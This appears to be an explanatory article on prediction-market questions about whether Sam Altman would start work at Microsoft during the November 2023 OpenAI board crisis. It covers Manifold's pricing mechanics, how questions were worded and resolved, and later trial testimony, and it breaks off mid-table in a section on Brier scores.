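# Manifold questions on whether Sam Altman would start work at Microsoft, November 2023

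## The OpenAI board crisis and how a Manifold question works

In November 2023 users of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, traded on whether Sam Altman would start work at Microsoft. The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November. On 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft, but about two days later OpenAI took him back. The questions were therefore short-lived, and their prices moved while the people who would decide the outcome were still negotiating. To interpret those prices, readers need to know who could give Altman which job and how Manifold prices are formed.

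### From Friday to Sunday

OpenAI (2023) announced on Friday, 17 November, that Altman would leave both his post and the board, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would serve as interim chief executive while the company searched for a permanent one. The board's stated reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, but it gave no example. Altman had learned of the decision shortly before, on a video call that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had texted him to request the previous night. Sutskever was one of the four remaining directors; the other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work for OpenAI. Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman, was not on the call. The announcement said he would give up the chair but keep his job, reporting to the new chief executive, but he quit the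 same day.

Over the weekend a group of executives and investors tried to get Altman reinstated. On Sunday afternoon Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported in Bloomberg that talks had stalled over the board's membership and role, though a decision to restore Altman could still come quickly. Murati, the interim chief executive, was planning to rehire Altman and Brockman. That night Sutskever told staff that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch, would replace her as interim chief executive, according to *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023). The directors had not accepted the proposed terms for Altman's return, Fox Business reported in *Microsoft hires Sam Altman after OpenAI board decides to not reinstate him*.

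Fortune posted the Bloomberg story, with the phrase "could come quickly," at 4:24 p.m. New York time. At 11:55 p.m. that day, it posted the story about Shear, OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Anyone betting on the outcome had about seven and a half hours between the two stories.

### What Microsoft could and could not do

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. Nobody consulted Microsoft's executives about Altman's dismissal, and the company learned of it minutes before the public did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft’s answer to OpenAI inquiry* (2023).

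The explanation lies in OpenAI's legal structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, whose returns were capped. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia Law School blog, describes Microsoft as a minority owner of one company in this group and says the nonprofit's board controlled every company in it. The operating agreement of the company in which Microsoft invested advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft later denied owning a stake at all, but either way its investment gave it no vote on who ran OpenAI.

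Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors could not vote out the directors, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, and the directors had no duty to earn them a return. Microsoft did have practical leverage, because OpenAI's technology ran on computing resources that Microsoft supplied and could in principle withhold.

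Those same resources made Microsoft a plausible employer for Altman. It could pay for and equip a new research team, and OpenAI's board had no say in whom it hired. Returning him to his old job required the board's agreement, which Microsoft could only press for. Microsoft was reportedly still working for his reinstatement late on Sunday, hours before Nadella's announcement (Robison, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Whether Altman would ever start at Microsoft therefore depended a good deal on whether OpenAI's four directors changed their minds.

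### Mana, shares and prices

A user can post a question on Manifold without the site's approval, and other users trade on it. James Grugett, one of Manifold's founders, counts this lack of a "moderation gate" among the main reasons for the site's success and contrasts Manifold with Metaculus, another forecasting site, on this point.

Traders bet mana (Ṁ), the site's play currency. Manifold gave new users Ṁ500 for free, according to its FAQ, which is undated but apparently from about 2023. Users could buy more at Ṁ100 to the dollar. They could not turn mana back into cash, but they could have Manifold donate its value to a charity at the same rate. Traders stood to gain mostly reputation among other traders.

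Traders use mana to buy shares. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the question resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO; a NO share does the reverse. The price is the current cost of a YES share, and people read it as the traders' probability of YES. For example, if a YES share costs Ṁ0.50 and a trader thinks the chance of YES is 60%, each share is worth Ṁ0.60 to that trader on average. The trader therefore has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up.

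No second person has to take the other side of the bet. An automated market maker, which is a formula with a pool of shares behind it, always quotes a price and moves it with each trade. If the pool holds y YES shares and n NO shares, then for a question that opened at 50%

price of YES = n / (y + n)

and YES grows dearer as YES shares leave the pool. Every mana that a trader pays in creates one YES share and one NO share. The site can always afford this, because exactly one of the two will pay out Ṁ1. The trader receives shares of the chosen kind and the rest stay in the pool. One condition fixes how many the trader receives: the product y × n has to be the same after the trade as before it.

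*Designing Prediction Markets* derives the condition from the requirement that the price of a share equal the probability. When a trader spends a very small amount dm on YES and receives ds shares, the pool gains dm NO shares and its stock of YES shares changes by dm − ds. The product y × n therefore changes by (y + n) × dm − n × ds. At the quoted price, the trader pays dm = ds × n / (y + n), so the change is zero.

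Creators could also open a question at another probability p. The market maker then keeps the weighted geometric mean y^p × n^(1−p) constant, according to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, from about 2022. When p is one half, this is equivalent to keeping the product y × n constant.

In an invented example that ignores any fees, a pool holds 100 YES and 100 NO shares, so their product is 10,000 and the price is 50%. A trader bets Ṁ20 on NO.

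1. The Ṁ20 creates 20 YES and 20 NO shares, and the pool now holds 120 of each.
2. With 120 YES shares in the pool, the product returns to 10,000 only if the NO shares drop to 10,000 / 120 = 83.33.
3. The trader receives the difference, 120 − 83.33 = 36.67 NO shares.
4. The new price of YES is 83.33 / (120 + 83.33), or 41%.

If the question resolves NO, the trader collects Ṁ36.67 for the Ṁ20. A second Ṁ20 bet on NO would buy only 31.90 shares, because the first bet raised the price of NO, and would lower the price of YES to 34%.

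### Why a new question swings

Twenty mana was worth twenty cents, and in the example it moved the forecast by nine percentage points. The size of the pool decides how far a given bet goes. These figures, again invented, all start from a price of 50%:

| YES and NO shares in the pool (each) | Price after a Ṁ20 bet on NO | Mana needed to push the price to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34% | Ṁ37 |
| 100 | 41% | Ṁ73 |
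| 1,000 | 49% | Ṁ732 |

New questions sat near the top of this table. The creator's default contribution to the pool was Ṁ100 in the 2022 guide and Ṁ50 in the FAQ of about 2023. The pool then grew as traders joined. Manifold's undated *Guidance for running a market* sets the site's own contribution at Ṁ20 for each of the first 50 traders and Ṁ5 for each one after that, so a question with 50 traders would have gained Ṁ1,000. Limit orders, which are standing offers to buy at a stated probability, also steadied prices, because a bet has to use them up before it can move the price past that point.

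In the first minutes of a question, a single trader can move the price a long way. A newcomer who put the entire free balance of Ṁ500 on NO could take a pool of 100 and 100 from 50% to below 3%. The trader would get 583.33 NO shares and gain only Ṁ83.33 if right. Someone who still thought the probability was 50% could restore the old price with Ṁ83.33 and would get 583.33 YES shares, at about Ṁ0.14 each. Traders therefore have an incentive to correct large errors, but until others notice a jump in the price and trade against it, it may reflect only one person's opinion or haste.

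### Who declares the outcome

The user who wrote a question normally resolved it, meaning they declared the outcome and the site then paid out the shares. Manifold asked creators to write clear resolution criteria, the conditions for YES and NO, but let them use their judgment. Creators could also resolve a question to a percentage between YES and NO, or cancel it and return everyone's mana. They could even hold shares in their own questions. Grugett recalls that nearly everyone thought this arrangement was crazy when the founders first described it.

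A creator can resolve a question wrongly, and Manifold's position on that risk changed. A community FAQ from 2022 asked what happens in such a case, and Manifold answered, "Nothing." By May 2023 the staff were willing to intervene. Traders on a question about a forthcoming public statement on AI risk suspected that its creator, who was new to the site, might buy YES shares and then resolve the question to YES whatever happened. The staff promised to correct a false resolution, so that people could bet on the event without also having to guess whether the creator was honest. The FAQ of about 2023 also allows the staff to step in under "exceptional circumstances".

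The fullest account of these powers is in Manifold's rules for moderators, which are undated, so some details may not have applied in November 2023. Under these rules, a moderator could resolve a question with an obvious answer if the creator had been inactive for two weeks, or if an active creator had not replied within a day of a reminder. A moderator could reverse a resolution when everyone agreed that it was wrong under the written criteria. If the creator's reading could be defended, "even if poorly", moderators could comment but had to let the resolution stand.

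That last rule makes the wording of a question important. A creator who declared that Altman had started at Microsoft while he was still running OpenAI would have faced a correction, but creators had much more freedom in deciding whether an announced hire with no first day at work counts as "joining". A careful trader would therefore have been betting partly on how the creator was likely to read the question.

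### The first questions

By Saturday, 18 November, less than 24 hours after the dismissal, Manifold users had created many questions about it, some of them near duplicates. Several were about why the board had acted, including one on what exactly Altman had been "not consistently candid" about. Others were about what would happen next, and Murati led the one on who would be OpenAI's next permanent chief executive. Traders thought Altman would probably not return within a year, and their best guess was that in six months he would be founding another company.

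Those were reasonable readings of Friday's announcement, but they soon turned out to be wrong. Murati lost even the interim post on Sunday, and Altman was back within the week. Because users could post a question within hours, they were betting on events that almost nobody outside a small group knew anything about.

Writing questions quickly also led to poor drafting. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), a review of forecasting sites written two weeks later, discussed the big question on why the board fired Altman, which had drawn Ṁ1.7 million in trading, or $17,000 at the rate for buying mana. Anybody could add an answer, and people added the same one in different words, such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative". This split the probability among duplicates until, in the reviewer's judgment, the graph was uninformative. The review concluded that "why" questions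 are hard to design. It is easier to write a yes-or-no question about whether someone starts a job, because there is an event to look for.

Even so, a single word could limit how far a price moved. When the news about Shear broke on Sunday night, Manifold's traders did not treat him as certain to be OpenAI's next chief executive, most likely because his appointment was interim and they were betting on who would hold the job permanently.

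## The Microsoft announcement and the trading of 20 and 21 November

Nadella posted his announcement at 2:53 a.m. New York time on Monday, 20 November (07:53 UTC, still Sunday night in California), about three hours after Fortune's story on Shear. He wrote that Altman and Brockman "will be joining" Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, but gave no start date.

The future tense in the announcement mattered for a question about starting work, because a company can announce a hire before the new employee has signed anything, and Altman had spent the weekend trying to get his old job back. Robison, writing less than an hour after the post, reported a hire. Big Technology's *Sam Altman To Microsoft*, a newsletter piece on what the move meant for the industry, reported that the two men had given up on returning to OpenAI and agreed to join Microsoft, though its subtitle included the question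 "will he actually go?"

### Monday's news

In a post that Windows Central reproduced, Brockman soon named five people as the new team's "initial leadership". The five were Brockman, Altman and three OpenAI colleagues, including the research scientist Szymon Sidor and the head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry. The plan had therefore gone somewhat further than one post by Nadella, but Brockman didn't give a start date either.

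OpenAI's employees then wrote to the board, threatening to quit and possibly join Microsoft unless the directors resigned. "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees," they wrote, as quoted by Fortune (2023). Early reports put the number who might leave at over 500. Search Engine Land later reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed.

The letter could reasonably have moved a question on Altman's job at Microsoft in either direction. It made the new team look more real, because he would have most of his old staff with him. It also put pressure on the board to take him back, in which case he would probably never start at Microsoft. A better offer from Microsoft to the staff increased that pressure, because the directors stood to lose more by holding out.

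Journalists at Fortune read the situation differently that morning. At 11:33 a.m., Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that Altman and Brockman "now work for Microsoft". Six minutes later, Fortune published *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, in which its editor-in-chief, Shontell (2023), wrote that Altman could still return if the board changed its mind.

Shontell's reading soon gained support. *Sam Altman is still trying to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023), published by the technology site The Verge, cited several sources who said that Altman and Brockman were still willing to return if the directors who had fired them stepped aside. It also reported that Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, now supported him and had joined the employees' threat to leave. The board had four directors, so a majority needed three votes, and two of the remaining three (D'Angelo,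 McCauley and Toner) would have to change their minds. The Verge reported separately that Altman was not yet in Microsoft's staff directory. This was good evidence that he had not started work there, but weak evidence about where he would end up, since new employees often wait some days for an entry.

When a Bloomberg TV interviewer pressed Nadella on whether Altman and Brockman were actually Microsoft employees, he replied, "So they're all in the process of joining," and changed the subject, according to an article that AIPressRoom reposted. He was more willing to discuss changes to OpenAI's governance. In another remark he spoke of working with Altman "irrespective of what configuration". TechCentral reported that a group of OpenAI's investors was still pushing for Altman's return as chief executive, and that Nadella said he was open to it.

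Commentators disagreed about which outcome Microsoft should prefer. *Betting on Sam Altman*, a newsletter from The Investor's Podcast, quoted the technology analyst Ben Thompson as saying one could argue that Microsoft had "just acquired OpenAI for $0". TechCentral wrote that the hire was not ideal for either Altman or Microsoft. If Nadella was content with both outcomes, as he said, his announcement was weaker evidence that Altman would take the Microsoft job than it first appeared, because he could make the offer in earnest and also hope that Altman would not need it.

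### The questions on Manifold

No public copy of a Manifold question about Altman starting at Microsoft has been found, so the exact titles, creators, criteria, trader numbers and prices of those questions are undocumented. Some related questions survive and give an idea of how such a question might have worked.

The closest question is Manifold's *Will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start a new AI company*, which copied a Metaculus question and was to resolve the same way. It would resolve YES if, before 1 January 2025, both men were cofounders of the same new company that aimed to train foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), or both were employees of the same existing one, other than OpenAI. Nadella's announcement alone would not have met these criteria, because the two men had to be employees. A short stay would have been enough, since the criteria set no minimum. If Altman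 had started at Microsoft without Brockman, the question would have resolved NO.

The surviving copy of that page shows 42 traders and a price of 3%, but it appears to date from late 2024, so it doesn't show what traders thought on 20 November 2023. It also lists two similar questions with different prices. One, on whether Altman would cofound "a serious OpenAI competitor" by the end of 2024, stood at 2%, and the other, on whether he would found an OpenAI competitor by the same date, stood at 8%. The word "serious" may explain part of the gap, and thin trading may explain the rest.

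A user called Jacob ran a broader question, "What will Sam Altman do by June 1, 2024?", and invited others to add answers. Somebody may well have added Microsoft. Accrue, a site that lists Manifold questions by creator, shows only that the question attracted 71 traders and has resolved. Jacob's other questions on the crisis drew even fewer traders, including eight for one about why the board had issued no further statement as of Monday, 20 November.

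The criteria for resolving a question YES would have mattered at least as much as who was trading. Two questions from the same weeks on Polymarket, a site where people bet real money, could resolve YES on an announcement alone. One asked whether Altman would announce a new company by 24 November, and the company did not have to exist by then. The other asked whether he would rejoin OpenAI's board by 30 November, and an announcement was enough "regardless of when his rejoining goes into effect". Struct, a site that lists past Polymarket trading, reproduces the criteria for both.

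If a creator had applied that standard to Microsoft, Nadella's post at 2:53 a.m. on Monday would have settled the question. If the question had required employment, traders would have had to consider whether Altman had signed a contract and when it took effect. A question about whether he had started work would have required a first day on the job. These three versions could easily have had very different prices at the same moment, even if traders agreed on the facts.

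It was also debatable whether the Microsoft team was a new company. Nadella called it a team, while the employees' letter called it a "new subsidiary". Polymarket's criteria for its question on a new company required the announcement to refer explicitly to the creation of one, which probably ruled out Nadella's post. Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events, had a question on whether Altman would announce a new AI organization, and its rules explicitly excluded "his Microsoft role, which was announced on November 20, 2023".

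### The prices on his return to OpenAI

Traders also bet directly on Altman's return, and some of those prices survive. The best record is for Polymarket's "Sam back as CEO of OpenAI". According to Struct, it would resolve to Yes if Altman resumed his role by 11:59 p.m. New York time on 31 December 2023, based on official statements from OpenAI and Altman and a consensus of credible reporting. These rules did not explicitly say that an announcement would be enough.

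CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023), published on 21 November, reported that the price had been about 10% a day earlier, so the low point came at roughly the time of the news about Shear and Microsoft. The price then rose, dropped to as little as 18% by midday on Monday, climbed back to 50%, and stayed between 48% and 53% for much of the afternoon. Late in the American day Bloomberg reported intensive negotiations to reunite the company, and the price was 55% when CoinDesk published.

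Only the last of these moves has a reported cause, since CoinDesk links it to the Bloomberg story. The Verge's report that Altman's move to Microsoft was not settled could plausibly explain the much larger rise from 18% to 50%, and so could the growing number of signatures on the employees' letter. Their effects can't be separated without the times of individual trades.

By then, only 225 traders had bet a total of $210,579 on the question, more than half of the $367,000 traded over its whole life.

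Polymarket also had a question on whether Shear would be OpenAI's chief executive at the end of the week. Its price fell as low as 32% during Monday and stood at 68% in CoinDesk's report. That 68% and the 55% chance of Altman's return add up to 123%, but they could both be right because the questions had different deadlines. If Shear had a 68% chance of still being in charge at the end of the week, Altman had at most a 32% chance of being back by then. At least 23 points of his 55% would have to come from a return between that weekend and 31 December. Together, the prices implied that the crisis was quite likely to drag on. Traders may have believed that, but the question on Shear had much less money in it, and it is also possible that nobody had made the two prices consistent.

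CoinDesk, citing The Information, reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had refused the board's offer to replace Altman and merge the two companies. This left the board with one fewer alternative to Shear, whose staff were threatening to leave.

On Manifold, the relevant question was *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI at the end of 2024?* It depended only on who held the post on that date, and its creator specified that leaving and returning would still count as YES. A later copy of the page lists 633 traders, far more than the questions above. It also shows one trade from before Altman's return, in which someone bet Ṁ20 on YES and moved the price from 11% to 12%. The trade is undated, but earlier commenters had asked why the price was so high and whether there was news of a return. It was therefore probably made in the hours after the weekend's talks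 failed, when Polymarket's price was about 10%.

That Ṁ20 bet raised the price by only about one percentage point. In a pool that had held 100 shares of each kind at 50%, it would have raised the price from 11% to about 23%. So either the pool was much deeper or other traders had standing orders to sell near that price, and in both cases the low price reflected more than one person's pessimism.

The comments also suggest that many of these traders knew little. One had sold their NO shares and admitted to having "no real feel for what the probability should be now". Another joked that betting a few mana on NO was a cheap way to find out who the OpenAI insiders were. A sudden jump in price may be the first public sign of what insiders know, but other traders cannot tell it apart from a jump caused by a rumor.

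Surviving graphs are also an unreliable way to match price swings to news, because embedded copies can have the wrong timing. Astral Codex Ten reproduced a graph for a Manifold question that had opened in September, and it showed the firing, the first plan to bring Altman back, the collapse of that plan and the success of the second. The reviewer noticed that the price slid gradually from October in the embedded copy, but on Manifold's own site it held steady and then collapsed on the day of the firing. He suspected a bug.

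Kalshi also took bets on Altman's return. The Investor's Podcast printed Kalshi's chart beside Polymarket's, but no reliable figure is available for Kalshi's price on 20 and 21 November.

### From the return to the Microsoft job

A price on Altman's return also implies a limit on the probability that he would start work at Microsoft, assuming he could do only one of the two by a given deadline. The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%, so a 55% chance of return leaves at most 45% for Microsoft.

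That is only a ceiling, because Altman could also have done neither. He could have founded a company, which had been the best guess of Manifold's traders on the day after the firing. He could also have still been negotiating when the deadline passed, or have agreed on a start date after it. To get from the ceiling to a forecast, a trader needs one more number:

P(Microsoft) = (1 − P(return)) × P(Microsoft, if he does not return)

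The table applies this to Polymarket's prices. The last column uses an illustrative 80% chance that Altman would start at Microsoft by 31 December if he did not return to OpenAI.

| Time | Price of a return | Ceiling for Microsoft | Microsoft, on the 80% assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day before CoinDesk's report | 10% | 90% | 72% |
| Monday's low, by midday | 18% | 82% | 66% |
| Monday afternoon | about 50% | 50% | 40% |
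| CoinDesk's report, 21 November | 55% | 45% | 36% |

On that assumption, the chance of Altman starting at Microsoft halved within about a day, entirely because his prospects at OpenAI had improved. Microsoft still wanted him, and the team had its first leaders.

The ceiling holds only if the two outcomes exclude each other. Altman could have started at Microsoft on a Monday and gone back to OpenAI two weeks later, in which case questions on both would have resolved YES. The chance of this has to be added to the ceiling, so if it was 5%, a 55% chance of return would have left up to 50% for Microsoft. Nadella's phrase "in the process of joining" makes this more plausible, since the paperwork might have gone through while the talks with the board continued. If a creator was willing to count the announcement as joining, the ceiling did not apply, because the Microsoft question would already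 have been a YES whatever happened at OpenAI.

Deadlines matter for the same reason, because the longer a Microsoft question ran, the more time Altman had to return to OpenAI and then leave for Microsoft after all. Manifold's question on the end of 2024 is especially unhelpful here, because he could have worked at Microsoft for most of a year and still have been OpenAI's chief executive on the last day. As one trader pointed out in the comments, he could also "rejoin but leave within a year". The question's price of 11% or 12% therefore put no firm upper or lower limit on the probability that he would start work at Microsoft.

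When two outcomes exclude each other, traders can profit if the prices add up to more than 100%. Suppose that on one site Altman's return to OpenAI trades at 55% and the Microsoft job at 60%, for a total of 115%. A NO share on the return costs 45 cents and a NO share on the Microsoft job costs 40 cents, so the pair costs 85 cents. If Altman can't do both, at least one share pays a dollar and the trader makes at least 15 cents. Buying NO on both questions also pushes the prices down until they no longer add up to more than 100%. But if Altman does both, neither share pays and the trader loses the 85 cents.

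This works less well between sites, because a trader could not use a gain in mana on Manifold to cover a loss in dollars on Polymarket. The prices also had to come from the same moment. When the chance of a return rose from 18% to 50% in an afternoon, a Microsoft price from noon and a return price from four o'clock could add up to well over 100% without anyone having made a mistake.

A commenter on the question about the end of 2024 linked to another question, on whether OpenAI's board would fire Altman, as a "possible arb", meaning an arbitrage, or a chance to profit from inconsistent prices. The commenter added that the two questions' resolution criteria were not exactly the same.

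## Altman's return to OpenAI and how the questions resolved

Late on Tuesday, 21 November, California time (22 November UTC), OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive. CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* (2023) listed a new initial board of Bret Taylor (a former Salesforce executive, as chair), the economist Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman to stay on the board, and Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats.

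Microsoft published Altman's and Nadella's reactions on its blog that night. Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, called the new board a "first essential step" toward more stable governance and wrote that Altman and Brockman had a key role to play at OpenAI. He didn't mention the research team he had announced for them two days earlier.

The plan for that team had lasted about 46 hours. Nadella (2023) announced it at 07:53 UTC on 20 November, and Microsoft added the news of the return to its blog at 10:15 p.m. on 21 November. The blog gives no time zone, but it dates the original announcement to 19 November, which fits Pacific time and not New York time, so the update came at 06:15 UTC on 22 November.

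### How the Microsoft questions resolved

There is no known record of how any Manifold question about Altman starting work at Microsoft resolved, or of a creator explaining a resolution or anyone disputing one. Any question that required him to start work there within the following weeks should have resolved NO, because he returned to OpenAI and there is no sign that he ever started at Microsoft.

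It is less clear when a creator would have resolved a question to NO. A creator can resolve to YES as soon as the event happens, but NO is certain only once the deadline has passed. On 22 November OpenAI had only an agreement in principle for Altman's return, and he could still have gone to Microsoft if it had collapsed. Some creators would have resolved to NO that morning, and more cautious ones would have waited.

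Polymarket's question on Altman's return to OpenAI had the same kind of delay. OpenAI, Altman and Nadella had all announced his return, but CoinDesk reported on 22 November that the question had not yet resolved because nobody had submitted an outcome to UMA, the system that settles Polymarket's questions. The profits CoinDesk listed imply that a YES share was worth about 98 cents. One trader had bought at an average of 65 cents and was up 50%, and another had bought at 46 cents and was up 114%. The price was probably below a dollar because traders had to wait for payment and there was a small risk that the deal would fail. The largest holder of NO shares, who traded under the name Ilya Sutskever, had lost about $10,000.

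When traders have to wait longer for a question to resolve, its price can stay slightly too high because they gain so little by correcting it. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question on Altman and Brockman stood at 3% in late 2024, so a trader who was sure of NO could have paid Ṁ0.97 for a share and gained Ṁ0.03 at the end of the year. The forecast on Metaculus, where nobody has to tie up money to lower a probability, ended at 0.1%.

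Some questions became moot when Altman returned to OpenAI. On 21 November, RyanBeck (2023) opened a Metaculus question on when Altman and Brockman would release an AI model or a new feature for one. Metaculus annulled it on 29 November, a week after the announcement of Altman's return. A Manifold creator could also have canceled a question about, for example, what Altman's Microsoft team would build. Canceling a question on whether he would start work at Microsoft would have been harder to defend, because his return to OpenAI answered it.

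### Four wordings of the same question

A question could have used any of several verbs for the move to Microsoft, and the facts fit some better than others. The last column below gives the most likely result if the creator read the words in their ordinary sense.

| Wording | In favor of YES | In favor of NO | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is hired by" | Robison's headline had Nadella hiring Altman | No known contract | YES |
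| "joins" | Altman wrote that he had "decided to join" | Nadella wrote "will be joining" | NO, with room for dispute |
| "is employed by" | Meyer wrote that Altman and Brockman "now work for Microsoft" | Nadella said they were "in the process of joining" | NO |
| "starts work at" | Brockman had named the team's first leaders | No start date or first day | NO |

"Is hired by" differs from the other wordings because, in ordinary English, a company has hired someone once the two sides agree, even if the job begins next month. Most reporters described the announcement that way, and the timeline on Manifold's page for the question about the end of 2024 includes the entry "Microsoft hires former OpenAI CEO Sam Altman". A creator who used "is hired by" and resolved the question to NO would have had to argue that an agreement without a known contract was not yet a hire.

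The case for saying Altman "is employed by" Microsoft is weaker than Meyer suggests. Altman was not in the staff directory, and *Is Sam Altman joining Microsoft?*, a Verge article reposted by AIPressRoom, reported that Microsoft had not yet detailed his appointment to employees in a company-wide memo.

The published rules for Kalshi's *Sam Altman starts new company before 2024?* required a new organization doing AI-related work and did not count a vague post such as "new thing coming soon". Kalshi wrote the rules after Nadella's announcement, so it could settle in advance that the Microsoft role would not count by excluding it by name. Without that clause, there would have been a real argument for Yes, since the rules accepted an announcement that an organization "will be" formed. The question expired with the outcome "Doesn't start".

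Kalshi's page is inconsistent about the deadline, though. The title and rules set it before 2024, but the description refers to whether Altman will start a venture "by the end of 2024". The description also states as fact, in substance, that Microsoft "has hired" him, which might have led traders to treat the move as complete.

Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start a new AI company* (2023) opened on 18 November, two days before Nadella's post, so it was not written with Microsoft in mind. Its title referred to joining "a competitor to OpenAI", but its criteria did not require Altman and Brockman's new employer to compete with OpenAI. This difference could have mattered because Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, and it was debatable whether it was also a competitor.

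The question drew 130 forecasters and resolved No. This is the nearest thing to a documented ruling on "is employed by", but it is not conclusive, because someone could also have chosen No after deciding that Microsoft did not fit the description of a company that aimed to train foundation models.

### Who settles an unclear case

On Manifold, a question's creator would normally have decided what "joins" meant, and moderators could step in if needed. Some creators acknowledged how personal such decisions could be. *Will, in a year, the new OpenAI board appear to be politically independent* "resolves to my judgement", its creator wrote, or to that of a council of moderators if traders disputed it. The creator also called the question "incredibly fuzzy and subjective".

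On Kalshi and Polymarket, someone other than the person who thought of a question decides how it resolves. According to a 2026 edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a Kalshi staff member decides whether events meet the criteria. On Polymarket, owners of the cryptocurrency UMA stake their holdings on a vote, and those on the losing side forfeit them to the winners. Each voter therefore wants to vote with the majority, and the true answer is the most natural one for strangers to converge on. Owners also have a reason to protect the system's reputation, because UMA loses value if people stop trusting the system.

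This usually works, but one of the column's examples resembles the Altman case. In February 2025 the United States and Ukraine appeared to agree on a minerals deal. Polymarket's voters decided that this was not a full agreement, and the deal then fell apart. In March holders of YES shares tried again, when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting. A Polymarket employee recommended NO with two minutes left, saw that it was too late to change the outcome of the vote, and switched the recommendation to YES, which is how the question resolved. A Polymarket question on whether Altman had "joined" Microsoft would have had the same weakness, because the agreement was announced but came to nothing.

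Kalshi's method has a different risk, because it can resolve a question on an early report that is soon superseded. Its question on the size of the audience for the 2025 Oscars was to resolve when a major news source published the figures. The New York Times published preliminary numbers without labeling them as such and reported higher ones the next day, but Kalshi kept to the first article. If a Microsoft question had relied on the first report in a major outlet, Meyer's sentence on Monday morning could have resolved it as Yes, despite Altman's return on Tuesday.

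Disputes of this kind were already familiar in 2023. CoinDesk described one about the Titan, a submersible that imploded with its passengers aboard, in which UMA voters had to decide whether searchers had "found" it. They voted yes, and critics objected that a few large owners of the currency controlled the vote. Astral Codex Ten attributes most such cases to honest ambiguity rather than failures of the system, because nobody can write rules for every possible event. That seems right for Altman and Microsoft as well. A better procedure could have made the decision fairer, but "joins" would still have been ambiguous because Altman's job at Microsoft ended before it began.

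### How real the Microsoft job was

Traders on 20 November could not tell how far Microsoft's preparations had gone. More details came out in 2026, when a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission, and Microsoft was also a defendant. The background notes to Manifold's *Outcome of Musk v OpenAI?* give April as the start of the trial.

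Nadella acknowledged in testimony on 11 May that he had offered to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). The American Bazaar reported from the same testimony that Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours so that it could hire Altman, Brockman and potentially much of OpenAI's staff. The offer was serious, since Microsoft would not have needed the money or the subsidiary just to make a press announcement.

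The testimony also explains why Microsoft moved so quickly. Nadella wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting their own company or going to Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. California Insider reported that he said he offered the jobs because OpenAI's employees were planning to quit en masse. He announced the jobs before the employees' letter came out, so he must have been relying on earlier signs, such as the resignations over the weekend.

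Nadella had a stake in how Microsoft's role was seen, because Musk's side alleged that the company had helped to engineer a "coup" against OpenAI's board. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, though CoinDesk had reported in 2023 that he led the investors who were pushing for it. The two claims don't strictly conflict, but Microsoft was clearly involved. It had offered Altman a job, and in a text thread from November 2023, described by GeekWire, he discussed candidates for a new OpenAI board with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Brad Smith. Scott gave one candidate, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene, a "strong, strong no".

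It is harder to know how many employees would have followed him. The crisis put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Shontell warned in a headline on Monday that many people would "lose a lot of money" if the saga ended there. Microsoft's $29 billion was about a third of that valuation and was probably meant in part to make up for such losses, though no breakdown of the sum is available. Even if the staff meant their threat, they had a financial reason to prefer Altman's return over moving to Microsoft.

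No signed contract, salary or start date for Altman has come to light. The best evidence that he had accepted Microsoft's offer is his post on the night of his return, in which he wrote "when i decided to join msft on sun evening". He added that everything he had done in those days was meant to keep the OpenAI team together. Joining Microsoft with his colleagues would have served that purpose, as did returning to OpenAI.

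This evidence mainly helps estimate what Altman would have done if the talks with OpenAI had failed. The previous section's example put his chance of starting at Microsoft in that case at 80%, and the later evidence makes a high figure look reasonable. It is much weaker evidence that a trader should have expected the talks to fail. A trader who knew about the subsidiary and the $29 billion on Monday might have bought YES shares in a Microsoft question and still lost, because the same offer gave OpenAI's directors a reason to give in.

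### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Altman returned to OpenAI, so the outcome is 1 and a price of 10% on his return scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. The table gives the scores for prices on his return, including two Kalshi prices that The Investor's Podcast reported on Tuesday, 21 November.

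| Time | Site | Price of a return | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day before CoinDesk's report of 21 November | Polymarket | 10% | 0.81 |
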